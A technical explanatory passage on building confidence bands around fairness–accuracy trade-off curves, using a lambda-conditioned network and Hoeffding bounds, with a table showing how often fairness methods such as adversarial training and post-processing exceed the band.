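A trade-off curve comes from a finite test set, so the whole curve is uncertain. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* shows the same model's curve on two random test splits of a criminal justice dataset. One curve looks clearly worse than the other for accuracies between 62% and 66%.

To draw a band around the best achievable curve, the researchers first train a single network that takes λ as an extra input. They repeatedly sample λ at random during training, so the network learns to minimise the total loss for all the sampled values. They can then trace the curve by changing λ. In their experiments this took about 105 minutes, compared with 40 runs of about 100 minutes each for an ordinary sweep.

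They then measure accuracy and the group gap on data kept out of training and calculate a margin of error for each. One option for accuracy is Hoeffding's inequality, which makes very few assumptions. For a 95% interval on n texts:

margin = √(log(2/0.05) / 2n)

With 1,000 texts the margin is 4.3 points, and with 10,000 it is 1.4.

Suppose that at some λ the network's true accuracy is very probably at least 83% and its true gap very probably at most 14 points. The best possible model with 83% accuracy then has a gap of at most 14 points, because the network at this λ already achieves that. This gives the upper edge of the band, which is valid even if the network is badly trained. The lower edge is harder to set. If the network's accuracy is at most 87% and its gap at least 6 points, a better model might still have 87% accuracy and a smaller gap, so the researchers subtract an allowance for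 how far the network is from ideal. They estimate the allowance by training two ordinary models with random values of λ and lowering the edge if either does better than the network. This changed 2 of the 12 bands in their main results.

If a method's result lies above the band, its gap is larger than necessary at that accuracy, and the excess is unlikely to be due to chance in the test set. Methods whose results lie inside the band can't be ranked. The guarantee applies to each point separately, so someone who checks 40 points should expect a few errors.

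The researchers checked several methods on tabular data, face images and Jigsaw comments. These are the shares of results that lay above the band:

| Method | Larger gap than necessary |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% |
| Post-processing | 35% |
| Two versions of a score-matching penalty | 14% and 33% |
| Penalty based on smoothed score distributions | 3% |
| Ordinary sweep with a separate model for each λ | 2% |

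Post-processing did much worse in this study than in Cruz and Hardt's experiments. This study used a different post-processing algorithm and didn't search 1,000 models for the best scores to post-process, and two of its four datasets were images and text. The figures combine all the datasets, so they don't show how post-processing did on Jigsaw alone.

The single network may not always be good enough for this purpose. In Sakata and Fukuchi's tests, it had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods on all four datasets, and they note that it may need to be about twice as wide as an ordinary network to match separately trained models. If the network is poor, the upper edge of the band is still valid but too loose, so some methods that lose accuracy unnecessarily will pass the check.
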